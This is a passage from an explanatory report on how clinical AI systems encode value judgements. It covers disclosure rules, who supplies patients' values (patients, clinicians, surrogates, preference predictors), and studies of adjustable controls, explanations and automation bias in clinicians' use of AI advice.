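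In ordinary English, the "basis" of a recommendation includes its value judgements. A doctor who sees a patient's temperature, blood pressure and 6% risk of sepsis still can't tell why the software recommends antibiotics unless she knows that its threshold is 5%. But this is not explicit in the Act, and a developer could plausibly claim to meet the condition by showing the medical inputs, the logic and the evidence.

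### European rules on disclosure

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems. These include AI in medical devices that need approval from an outside body, including much diagnostic software, and AI for certain listed uses, such as emergency patient triage. Developers must give the hospital instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and human oversight, and the information staff need to interpret its output. These instructions could reasonably include a default threshold, but the Act does not mention value judgements.

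For medical devices, these duties were due to start on 2 August 2027, but a postponement that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 would move the start to 2 August 2028. Either way, they do not apply to medical devices in December 2026. For the listed uses, the postponement would move the start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. They can ask whoever used the system what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. This comes closer to disclosing values, because the priority given to one kind of error might well be a main element. But the right covers only the listed uses, not medical devices in general. Once it applies, a patient whom triage software sends to the back of the queue may be able to invoke it, but a patient whose cancer software favours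 surgery probably can't.

| Rule | Who receives the information | The closest it comes to values |
|---|---|---|
| US source attributes, until 28 December 2026 | Users of certified software | Funding source and intended use |
| FDA condition for exempt software | Health professionals | The basis of a recommendation |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Hospitals and other organisations using them | Purpose, risks and help with interpretation |
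| EU right to an explanation | People affected by listed uses | The main elements of the decision |

### Telling patients that AI was used

Some rules require only that patients learn they are dealing with AI. Since 2 August 2026, the EU has required chatbot providers to make this clear to users unless it is obvious. In California, clinics that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters must include a notice, unless a licensed professional has reviewed the message. Texas requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients.

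The case for telling patients is that some would act on the information. A patient might ask whether a doctor had also looked at the scan, or want a second opinion. Patients who find out later may also feel deceived, especially if they thought a sympathetic message came from their doctor.

However, doctors have used risk calculators and automatic readings of heart traces for decades without telling patients. If every hospital letter carries a notice about AI, patients will soon stop reading the notices. A notice could also frighten someone away from a tool that is more accurate than the alternative. A sensible rule is to tell patients about AI only when it could have changed what happens to them. They would be told about software that recommends against surgery, but not about software that corrects a doctor's spelling.

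Even then, a patient who is told only that AI was used learns nothing about the system's values. The man with back pain would know that software had helped with his advice, but not that the hospital's system favoured scans and his insurer's favoured waiting.

Fuller disclosure can shift work from the developer to the patient. A woman who learned an hour ago that she has cancer might receive a page explaining that the hospital's model ranks beneficence above autonomy. She would have to understand the terms, work out whether the ranking affected the advice she received, and decide what to do about it, probably without being able to change the model or choose another. If she later regretted the treatment, the hospital could point out that it had told her about the ranking. Patients with little education, poor eyesight or no one to help them would struggle most, and their wishes may be the easiest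 to overlook.

This is a good argument against giving patients the full label, but not against disclosure. Someone has to read the technical details, and a hospital committee is better placed to do that than a patient. The committee can also reject a model whose defaults are unsuitable. The patient then needs to see only the judgement that affects her own decision, put as a question she can answer: "This advice assumes you would accept a harder treatment for a better chance of living longer. Is that right?" If she says no, the doctor should be able to change the setting or set the recommendation aside.

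## Who enters the values: patients, clinicians, surrogates and predictive models

A question such as "Would you accept a harder treatment for a better chance of living longer?" only helps if the answer reflects what the patient wants. The patient is the obvious person to ask, but many have never considered the trade-off, and some are unconscious. A doctor or relative may then answer for them, or a predictive model may estimate their answer.

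### Preferences that form during the questions

A patient knows whether she takes sugar in her tea, but if a nurse asks how many months of life she would give up to avoid permanently numb fingers, she probably has to work out her answer on the spot. Psychologists call this preference construction. Her answer may depend on the wording of the question, the order of the options and, if she answers with a slider, where it started. For example, a treatment sounds better if she is told that 90% of patients survive it than if she is told that 10% die.

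*Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) reviewed randomised trials of values-clarification exercises, which help patients work out what matters to them, for example by rating outcomes or listing pros and cons. Different exercises produced different results about what people cared about most, as they did for Veldwijk's lung cancer patients. In three trials on screening for bowel or prostate cancer, an exercise changed which feature people called most important but not whether they intended to be screened.

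Software that calculates its advice from the weights a patient states could reverse that advice because a question was worded differently, even though she hasn't changed her mind. Some preferences are much firmer, such as a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of blood. One way to tell firm preferences from unsettled ones is to ask the same question in two ways. If a patient accepts an operation described by its survival rate but declines it when she sees the death rate, the software should alert her doctor that she is undecided.

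### Trials of decision aids and values exercises

The latest Cochrane review of patient decision aids, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants. People who used an aid were 1.75 times as likely as those given usual care to make an informed choice that matched their values (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 2.13, from 21 trials).

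The reviewers have moderate confidence in that result. They have high confidence that aids improve knowledge, by about 12 points out of 100, and reduce uncertainty about personal values, by about eight points. Using an aid during an appointment added a minute and a half. It made no difference to how much people later regretted their decision.

Decision aids combine information with help in thinking about values, so we can't tell from these results how much that help contributes. Witteman and colleagues tried to isolate its effect. An explicit values exercise reduced the share of people whose choice conflicted with their stated values by 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 6) in the 11 trials that measured this outcome. The two reviews measured somewhat different outcomes, but clear information may well account for most of the benefit of decision aids.

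Multicriteria decision analysis, the method behind Annalisa, produced the best match between values and choices. This result may be partly circular, because the software shows patients the same match that the researchers measure. A patient who followed the software would count as a success even if her weights only reflected where the sliders started. Witteman and colleagues acknowledge that this similarity may explain the result. They also warn that many participants were making hypothetical decisions.

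### What patients leave out

Patients who describe their situation to a chatbot have to decide what to mention. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do this. They gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of everyday medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some participants could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used what they normally would at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites.

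Given the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, and did worse than people who didn't use them. The researchers read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 of them the user's first message left out necessary information. The user supplied more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Users also often ignored a correct suggestion from the model.

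The models date from 2024, and current ones may produce better questions. The study also concerned symptoms, not values. But patients are probably even more likely to leave out their values, because they may not realise that these are medically relevant. The man with the raised prostate blood test might not mention that he looks after his disabled wife and can't risk a week in hospital, because he may think of that as a domestic problem. A system that relies on him to volunteer this information would then fail to take it into account.

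Bean's team also replaced the participants with patients simulated by a language model. The simulated patients did better than the real people, and their results did not predict well which cases real people would find difficult. Tests like Basu's, in which researchers state the patient's values in one neat sentence, may therefore overestimate how well such systems work with the public.

### Measuring decision role

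Researchers often measure decision role with a single question that has five possible answers. *Families' Experiences of Surrogate Decision-Making and Challenges of Shared Decision-Making* reports the answers of 60 people in Japan:

| Preferred role | Share |
|---|---|
| I decide on my own | 1.7% |
| I decide after considering the doctor's opinion | 26.7% |
| We decide together equally | 43.3% |
| The doctor decides after considering my opinion | 25.0% |
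| The doctor decides alone | 3.3% |

A simple switch between "I decide" and "my doctor decides" would suit very few patients. Most of those who wanted the doctor to decide still wanted the doctor to hear their opinion.

In *How Much Decision Power Should (A)I Have?*, Kim, Vegt and colleagues (2024) took 27 women who had experienced pregnancy through an interactive story about pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The women had to decide about a nutritional supplement and later about delivering the baby early, and could use imaginary AI tools that calculated risks, recommended an option or made the decision for them. How much of the decision the women wanted to hand over depended on the person and the context, and the researchers concluded that it might change over time.

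Some patients may leave a decision to others only because they don't feel able to make it. In *Exploring Patient Participation in AI-Supported Health Care*, Arbelaez Ossa, Rost and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 patients in Basel. The patients often doubted that they could contribute much when AI was involved, and they relied on their doctors. In the Cochrane review, decision aids reduced the share of people who took a passive role by 28%. It therefore makes sense to explain the options before asking patients what role they want in the decision, and to ask again before a more serious one.

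### Clinicians' guesses

A doctor who recommends a treatment without asking about the patient's values is guessing them. Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn (2012), in *Patients' preferences matter*, call a wrong guess a "preference misdiagnosis". They describe Susan, a 78-year-old with heart failure and breast cancer, whose surgeon insists on a mastectomy. The operation goes well. She later learns that a friend of the same age chose hormone therapy instead, expecting to die of something else before the cancer caused trouble. Susan would have made the same choice if she had known about the option, but the hospital never finds out that anything went wrong.

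Mulley and colleagues cite research in which doctors believed that 71% of breast cancer patients considered keeping their breast a top priority, but only 7% of patients said so. Doctors also thought living as long as possible was a top priority for 96% of patients considering chemotherapy, when the figure was 59%. The first gap, of 64 points, is hard to dismiss, even though these figures come from one study and two of the three authors had financial ties to organisations that produce decision aids.

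Doctors' treatment preferences don't always differ from patients' in the same direction. The systematic review *Differences between physician and patient preferences for cancer treatments* found that patients cared more than doctors about the benefits of treatment and would accept more risk of side effects. In *Real-world implementation of a decision aid for treatment decisions*, a study of advanced pancreatic cancer, the treatment clinicians favoured usually matched the preferences of patients who wanted cancer drugs, but far less often those of patients who later preferred care aimed only at comfort. A fixed correction, such as always reducing the doctor's weight on survival, would therefore help some patients and harm others.

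Some doctors can predict what patients prefer as a group. In *Evaluating the concordance of physician judgments and patient preferences on AIDS/HIV therapy*, doctors answered a choice experiment as they thought their patients would, and the results closely resembled those from patients. Because the study compared groups, it doesn't show whether a doctor can predict what an individual patient wants, which may differ from what people with HIV usually want.

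In the survey *Patient preferences in geriatric wards*, 23 of 125 staff said that they followed patients' preferences without having clarified what those preferences were. Lack of time or resources was the most common reason for not involving patients.

Asking patients about their values is more reliable than inferring them from the medical record. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which patients' stated wishes for end-of-life care agreed with the orders in their records only 30.2% of the time. Software that took patients' values from those records would repeat the errors.

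*Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (Mulley et al., BMJ, 2012) suggests a better procedure. The doctor first sets aside what they would choose for themselves or their family, then uses data on what similar patients want to guess the patient's preferences, and tests the guess in conversation with her. If a well-informed patient's choice seems to contradict her stated priorities, the doctor points this out and encourages her to think further. Software could do the same when a patient's weights favour one option and she chooses another.

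### How accurately surrogates predict

Surrogates have a harder task, because the patient can't correct them. Many health systems expect them to use substituted judgement, choosing what the patient would have chosen. One of METHAD's inputs is how well the surrogate knows the patient's wishes, but surrogates may not be good judges of that.

Because unconscious patients can't say what they want, researchers ask people who still have capacity what they would want in an imaginary situation, and ask their surrogates to predict the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a systematic review of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were wrong about a third of the time, according to *Research Advance Directives*. A later review of scenarios involving dementia and other cognitive impairment, *Advance Care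 Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a median agreement of 71% (range 33% to 100%).

Being right two-thirds of the time is better than tossing a coin, but it may be no better than assuming that the patient wants what most people want. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patients and their surrogates considered imaginary strokes. The table compares the surrogates with someone who gives the majority's answer for every patient:

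| Choice for the patient | Surrogates correct | Majority answer correct | Patients in the minority whom surrogates predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% | 1 of 5 |
| Clot-removal procedure or the drug | 87% | 90.5% | 2 of 19 |
| Joining a standard clinical trial or taking the drug | 74% | 78.5% | 9 of 43 |

The surrogates did slightly worse than the majority answer in all three cases. What we most need from a surrogate is a warning that this patient differs from most others, and they usually missed it. (The majority answer, of course, misses it every time.)

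One reason surrogates misjudge what patients want is that they project their own wishes onto them. *Research Advance Directives* cites a study in which 62.5% of surrogates gave judgements that reflected what they themselves wanted for the patient. People who live together can also misjudge each other's wishes. In *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, 41.8% of people were wrong about how much their partner cared about choosing where to die.

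Talking beforehand may help surrogates, but the evidence is mixed. In a small 1997 trial, surrogates who had listened to the patient discuss her values with a researcher made more accurate predictions. Witteman and colleagues note that the benefit depended on how the researchers measured agreement.

Surrogates are probably more useful for reporting what a patient has said than for predicting what the patient would choose. A daughter may not know whether her father would accept a 20% chance of surviving with severe disability, but she may remember what he said when his brother was on a ventilator. Software should prompt her for such statements and record them, not only for a number.

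### Predicting preferences from data

About a quarter to a third of hospitalised adults lack decisional capacity when doctors need a major decision (*From inferring preferences to enabling choice*). Most people never write an advance directive (*Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*).

The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed filling this gap with a patient preference predictor. Researchers would survey many people about the treatments they would want if they lost capacity, and measure how their answers vary with characteristics such as age, sex and religion. Software would then estimate the probability that an unconscious patient would want a particular treatment. The majority answer in the stroke table is the crudest version of this prediction because it uses no personal characteristics.

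Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised patient preference predictor in 2024. They would further train a language model on material the patient had produced, such as emails, social media posts and records of earlier treatment decisions, and then ask it what the patient would choose. In principle, it could predict the choices of unusual patients whose preferences a survey misses.

One objection to the survey-based predictor concerns authenticity. Suppose a hospital withholds ventilation from a 75-year-old Catholic man because most people like him would refuse it. Even if the prediction is right, it is based on other people's reasons, not his. The personalised version partly answers this objection by using his own words. Supporters can also reply that a surrogate who projects her own wishes is no more faithful to him. But the objection still has some force, because a model may imitate how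 he writes without reproducing how he would reason about a ventilator.

A second problem is where his words come from. People write social media posts for an audience and rarely discuss intensive care in their emails. The messages may be decades old, and they contain his own and other people's secrets. Training the model on them without his permission would invade his privacy, even if the aim was to respect his wishes. The best safeguard is to build the model while he is well, with his consent, and let him choose the material. He could then answer some questions about treatment himself and compare his answers with the model's.

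*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) defends the idea partly because surrogates are often inaccurate and find the responsibility very stressful. A predictor might relieve a wife of the feeling that her husband's life depends on her guess. However, some patients would rather have their wife decide, even if software would predict their wishes more accurately. A system meant to follow patients' wishes also has to follow their preference about who decides.

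It is still unclear whether these models predict accurately. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) supports their use but says research has yet to show how their accuracy compares with that of surrogates. It also cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably, which limits any method that relies on past preferences. A good test would compare the model with both surrogates and the majority answer, and report its accuracy separately for patients who differ from the majority.

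Even with an accurate prediction of what a patient would want, someone has to decide how much worse one mistake would be than the other. Suppose a model gives a 40% chance that an unconscious man would want ventilation. If letting him die against his wishes is three times as bad as ventilating him for a few days against his wishes, doctors should ventilate when the chance is above 1 / (1 + 3), or 25%. At 40%, they should start the ventilator, and they can withdraw it later if they learn more about what he wanted.

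### Families that decide together

According to relational accounts of autonomy, patients rely on family, friends and doctors to work out what they value, and can still govern their own lives. These accounts reject the idea that people decide best when nobody influences them. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems as a Patient-Power-Up* (Parsons, Adams and Engelberts, 2025) follows the philosopher Joel Anderson in adding the condition that the patient must still feel that the decision is their own.

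Many Asian health systems formally recognise the family's role in decisions. Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025), in *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, argue that Western patients also consult their families, and that the two cultures differ more in theory than in practice. A slider that records only one person's answer does not suit either culture very well.

Averaging the family's answers would be worse. Carla, who was choosing between two cancer treatments, gives survival a weight of 0.5, which favours the gentler option B. If her husband gives it 0.8, the average is 0.65, which is above the flip point of 0.61, so the software would recommend option A instead.

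But Carla may care deeply about what her husband wants. She might accept a harder treatment to have more time with him, and the software shouldn't remove that preference as an error, because it would be her own value. The software could show the two sets of weights side by side, explain where they lead to different advice, and let Carla decide whether to change hers. She should also be able to enter her weights in private first, since a relative can pressure her.

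Allen and colleagues suggest that a language model could help by letting patients control what relatives see, preparing questions for a family discussion and recording the patient's considered view where it differs from the family's. A patient who wants her son to receive the diagnosis and speak to the doctors could say so in advance. The software shouldn't infer this preference from her nationality.

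### Using a language model to think

The same authors argue more broadly for language models as "scaffolding", meaning support that helps patients reason without deciding for them. A patient who says that independence matters to her may not know whether she means living at home, driving or washing without help. A model could ask about each and explain how the treatments would affect it. Patients sometimes keep questions to themselves for fear of wasting the doctor's time, and may find it easier to ask a machine.

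Allen and colleagues propose four stages for obtaining consent. First, the doctor and patient discuss the patient's goals. The patient then talks to the model at home for as long as she likes. Next, the model writes a report of her questions, concerns and possible misunderstandings. Finally, the doctor reads the report, discusses what remains unclear with the patient and obtains her consent.

This is more promising than having a model predict what she wants, but preference construction makes it risky. If three questions about survival come before any mention of quality of life, the model may help create the preference it later reports. Allen and colleagues recognise this danger, but reply that doctors also have to present information in some order, and that a hospital can audit a model's wording more easily than a doctor's.

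Helping patients is difficult to distinguish from steering them. If patients who use the model choose surgery less often, the model may have pushed them away from it or helped them understand it. Allen and colleagues would therefore check whether patients' choices stay stable, fit the values they expressed earlier and make sense in their own words. Randomly assigning patients to different question orders would also help. If those who hear about survival first end up valuing it more, the conversation is unintentionally shaping their values.

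Conversation may not work better than a structured exercise. Witteman's team found no strong results for open discussion overall. A British trial with 894 women who had heavy menstrual bleeding was an encouraging exception. Information alone didn't affect which treatment the women had, but adding an interview about their preferences led fewer of them to have surgery. The interviewers were people, so researchers would still need to test whether a language model can do as well.

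### Matching the source to the decision

These findings suggest a different source for each situation:

| Situation | Who should supply the values | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The patient has capacity and a firm view | The patient | Whether she understands the options |
| The patient has capacity but is unsure | The patient, with help from a clinician, family or a language model | Whether rewording or reordering the questions changes the answer |
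| The patient wants the doctor to decide | The patient states priorities and the doctor applies them | Whether the doctor has repeated the priorities back to her |
| The patient will soon regain capacity | The patient, later, if the decision can safely wait | Which treatments would close off other options |
| The patient lacks capacity and has a surrogate | The surrogate, using any directive and the patient's past statements | Whether the surrogate is describing the patient's wishes or their own |
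| Nobody knows what the patient wants | Clinicians decide on likely benefit and harm, perhaps with a tested predictor as further evidence | How often the predictor is wrong about unusual patients |

The screen should also show who entered each value and when. A weight of 0.8 on survival that the patient chose yesterday after a long conversation means something different from one that a doctor entered last year or a model inferred from her emails. Without this information, the next doctor to open the record will probably take any of these weights as the patient's own view.

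## How adjustable controls and explanations change users' decisions

Recording a patient's values correctly does no good unless they affect what the doctor and patient decide. Being able to inspect and adjust a system changes how people treat its advice, and it can affect three outcomes differently:

- **Trust** is users' willingness to rely on the system.
- **Accuracy** is how often their diagnoses or predictions are right.
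- **Match with the patient's values** is whether the decision fits what the patient cares about.

A slider might appeal to both the man with the raised prostate blood test and his doctor, and make them trust the software more. But the predicted risk of 10% could still be wrong, and the slider could still be set to a ratio of harms he never chose. Most experiments measure trust or accuracy, and many of the participants are neither clinicians nor patients.

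### Accepting an algorithm that users can change

People often stop using an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it makes smaller mistakes than they do. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether a little control would change this. Participants predicted the percentile ranks of 20 American high school students on a maths test, and earned more for accurate predictions. They could use a statistical model, but the researchers told them that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Before starting, most participants had to choose between the model's forecasts and their own. The table shows how many chose the model, depending on how much they could change its forecasts.

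| Permitted change | 288 people in a university laboratory | 816 online workers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Up to 2 percentiles | not tested | 68% |
| Up to 5 percentiles | not tested | 71% |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Any change, but to only 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | not tested |

Almost as many people chose to use the forecasts when they could adjust them by up to two percentiles as when they could adjust them by up to ten, even though a two-percentile change hardly matters when the typical error is 17.5. People with the two-percentile limit changed the forecasts by an average of only 1.3 percentiles.

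In a third study, 818 online workers made a first round of forecasts, learned how accurate they had been and chose a method for a second round. People who adjusted the model by up to ten points had an average error of 17.9, about the same as those who used it unchanged (18.2). The error was 20.3 for people who adjusted it freely and 24.5 for those who relied on their own judgement. Adjusting the model therefore did little or nothing for accuracy, and the benefit came from getting people to use the model at all. Having had some control also made people more willing to give it up. Of those who could adjust the model in the first round, 30% chose to use it unchanged in the second, compared with 12% of those who could not.

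Greater acceptance helped here because the model was more accurate than the participants. Suppose doctors make the right choice for 80 of every 100 patients on their own, and an adjustable control raises the share who follow the software from 47% to 70%. If the software is right for 90 patients, the number of right choices rises from about 85 to 87. If it is right for only 60, the same increase in use lowers the number from about 71 to 66.

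Dietvorst's participants were also adjusting a prediction, which later events can prove right or wrong. A patient who changes a decision threshold is stating a value, so there is no correct setting. Limiting forecasters to small changes kept them close to a good model, but the same limit would keep patients close to the developer's values. The finding about the two-point limit also suggests that a slider that almost never changes the advice, like those in the prostate screening version of Annalisa, might reassure patients as much as one that gives them real influence, though researchers would need to test this with patients.

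Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked whether seeing how a model works could replace being able to change it. Their 280 online participants predicted hourly bicycle rentals. Letting them adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bicycles raised the share who chose the model from 51.1% to 73.9%. Showing them charts of how temperature, time of day and other factors affected the model's predictions had a small effect that was not statistically significant.

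Charts are worth building as well as controls, because the purpose of transparency in medicine is to help users judge the advice. A chart that leads a doctor to reject a bad model serves that purpose. Seeing predictions can also be useful in itself. In Bohlen's study, 67 of the 68 people who did better than the model had access to its predictions.

### Pathologists and an adjustable image search

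Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, studied SMILY, an adjustable image-search prototype from Google, with pathologists. Pathologists who are unsure about a tissue sample often look for similar images from past patients. SMILY found such images and let pathologists refine the search by cropping the image to the part that mattered, marking good examples among the results, or moving sliders for features such as fused glands, which help to distinguish grades of prostate cancer.

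Twelve pathologists each assessed six difficult prostate images, three with SMILY and three with an ordinary search that had no refinement tools. They gave these average ratings on seven-point scales:

| | Ordinary search | SMILY |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the images found | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| Effort | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Trust in the system's capability | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| Trust in its benevolence | 2.6 | 5.8 |
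| Would use it in practice | 2.7 | 5.6 |

The pathologists' diagnoses were not significantly more accurate with SMILY, though a study of 12 people could detect only a large effect. The gain in trust had some basis, because a separate test had confirmed that the tools changed the search results as intended. Still, the biggest change was in perceived benevolence. A hospital that evaluated the software by asking doctors whether they trusted it would have judged it very successful without learning whether it improved any patient's diagnosis.

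The pathologists also used the controls to investigate the algorithm. When it returned a surprising image, they wondered whether it was wrong or had detected something they had missed. They could crop out a suspicious gland, search again and see whether the same image came up. Similarly, a doctor could test a treatment recommendation by changing the weight on survival and seeing whether the ranking changed.

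This kind of testing can turn into confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. Cai's team found no sign that it had made decisions worse, but one pathologist worried about moving a slider while "hoping to get that response back". A surgeon who favours an operation could raise the weight on survival until the operation ranked first, and then treat the ranking as independent support for that choice.

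### Explanations and wrong advice

An explanation should help a clinician notice when a system is wrong. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each hypothetical patient's respiratory failure. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from a model with a deliberate, systematic bias. The researchers randomly chose which clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

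| AI prediction | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Biased predictions lowered their accuracy, and explanations recovered 2.3 percentage points of that loss (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The explanations may have helped somewhat, but they clearly did not restore all the lost accuracy.

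A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, describes a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding an explanation raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant. In another study in the review, 118 people without medical expertise reported better understanding, trust and satisfaction with one type of explanation than with two others, though such ratings do not show that an explanation improves decisions.

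Language models can produce written explanations, which might work better than marking parts of an image. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases. A control group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

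| Format | GPT-4's first answer correct | Radiologists' gain over the control group | Radiologists who followed a wrong first answer with a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 30.6% |
| List of five | 65% | 2.5 points | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer's team argue that the reasoning helped radiologists identify GPT-4's errors, but this is true only in comparison with the list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong answers about as often as those who saw a bare diagnosis. Part of their advantage came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. The reasoning still had an advantage in one analysis that adjusted for this, but the advantage was no longer significant when the researchers looked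 only at cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format. The figures for wrong answers come from only four to seven cases per format.

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options can look complete, so doctors stop thinking about what is missing. Patients using software that ranks treatments could make the same mistake if the list omits palliative care, however carefully they set their weights.

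### Automation bias and complacency

Hospitals often respond to concerns about wrong advice by promising that a clinician will review it. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that people do not always review advice effectively or consistently. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues (2025) distinguish this from automation complacency, in which users assume that a system works and stop checking it. They argue that a product sold as decision support becomes a substitute for the decision if nobody has time to assess its recommendation.

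The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced readers, it fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

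Training in AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. They diagnosed six imaginary patients and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

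That average includes the three cases with correct advice, so if the errors affected only the other three, the loss in those was about 28 points. Using the AI was optional, but about 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors would have done better with no advice than with advice that was wrong half the time.

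Current models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4 or GPT-4o did, which should reduce the total harm. But a doctor who has seen a hundred good recommendations may check the next one less carefully. The radiologists in Dratsch's study may have done this after only ten.

Clinicians can also ignore good advice. In Spitzer's experiment, GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself. A screen that only made doctors more suspicious would reduce automation bias, but it would also lead them to miss some correct diagnoses.

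Most of this evidence comes from written cases or simulations. A trial in real care, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no sign that doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments. Researchers reading the clinical notes could identify which consultations had used the chatbot little better than chance, and they found no significant differences in diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the notes would look the same if the doctors had ignored the chatbot. The comparison also doesn't show what doctors would do with a wrong recommendation.

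### Time pressure and unused controls

Clinicians in a hurry have more reason to accept advice and less time to question it. In the pathology experiment *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), participants relied on AI significantly more under time pressure, and following incorrect AI advice appeared to hurt their performance more. However, time pressure also seemed to reduce their overall performance less when they had AI help. Time pressure may therefore increase both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice.

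Time also limits the use of controls. In Cai's study, pathologists typically spent 15 seconds on each slider adjustment and 91 seconds on a series of them. Choosing example images took 86 seconds per attempt. The pathologists had an hour and a half for six images, but a family doctor with a ten-minute appointment might never open the settings.

A control may do harm even if nobody uses it. In Dietvorst's first two studies, participants chose the model before they had adjusted anything, so the prospect of control was enough to persuade them. If patients react similarly, the presence of a slider could make them more willing to accept advice based on the default values. The record of who entered each value should therefore mark any default that nobody has confirmed. None of these experiments measured how often patients leave a value control untouched, but a hospital could easily find out from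 the software's logs.

### What clinicians want to know

Developers often respond to calls for transparency with technical details. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts focused on technical characteristics and performance measures, while the clinicians cared more about how to use and act on the output in their own work. What the clinicians needed to know depended on their role. They also learned about systems by experimenting with them, much as Cai's pathologists did.

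The interviews included too few people to show how common these views are, and they were not mainly about patients' values. But they suggest how to present a default to a clinician. The label "Decision threshold: 5%" is accurate but doesn't show how to use it. If the same judgement were written as "This advice treats a missed cancer as 19 times as bad as a needless biopsy. If your patient disagrees, change it here", the clinician would know how to act on it.

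The clinicians largely left questions of trust and accountability to institutions, and they reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with uncertainty or errors. If this is typical, doctors will tend to assume that the hospital has already checked the default values. They may also hesitate to change a setting if they don't know who would be responsible for the result.

### Measuring the match with patients' values

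Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, criticise researchers for judging clinical AI mainly by trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task. They point out that clinicians often follow part of a recommendation, and that even a wrong diagnosis from the AI may prompt a useful test. Explanations can help clinicians talk to patients even if they don't improve diagnoses. They focus mainly on the benefit to clinicians, but they also suggest evaluating simulated doctor-patient conversations, where researchers could check whether the patient's priorities affected the decision.

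Trials of patient decision aids already measure whether choices match values, as the Cochrane review shows, but the experiments above did not. They required a correct answer, such as the true diagnosis or the student's actual percentile, and a preference-sensitive decision has no answer that is correct for every patient.

Automation bias about values may be harder to detect than automation bias about diagnoses. A later test may expose a wrong diagnosis that a doctor accepted, but nobody may notice that the doctor accepted a default that doesn't suit the patient, as with Susan's mastectomy.

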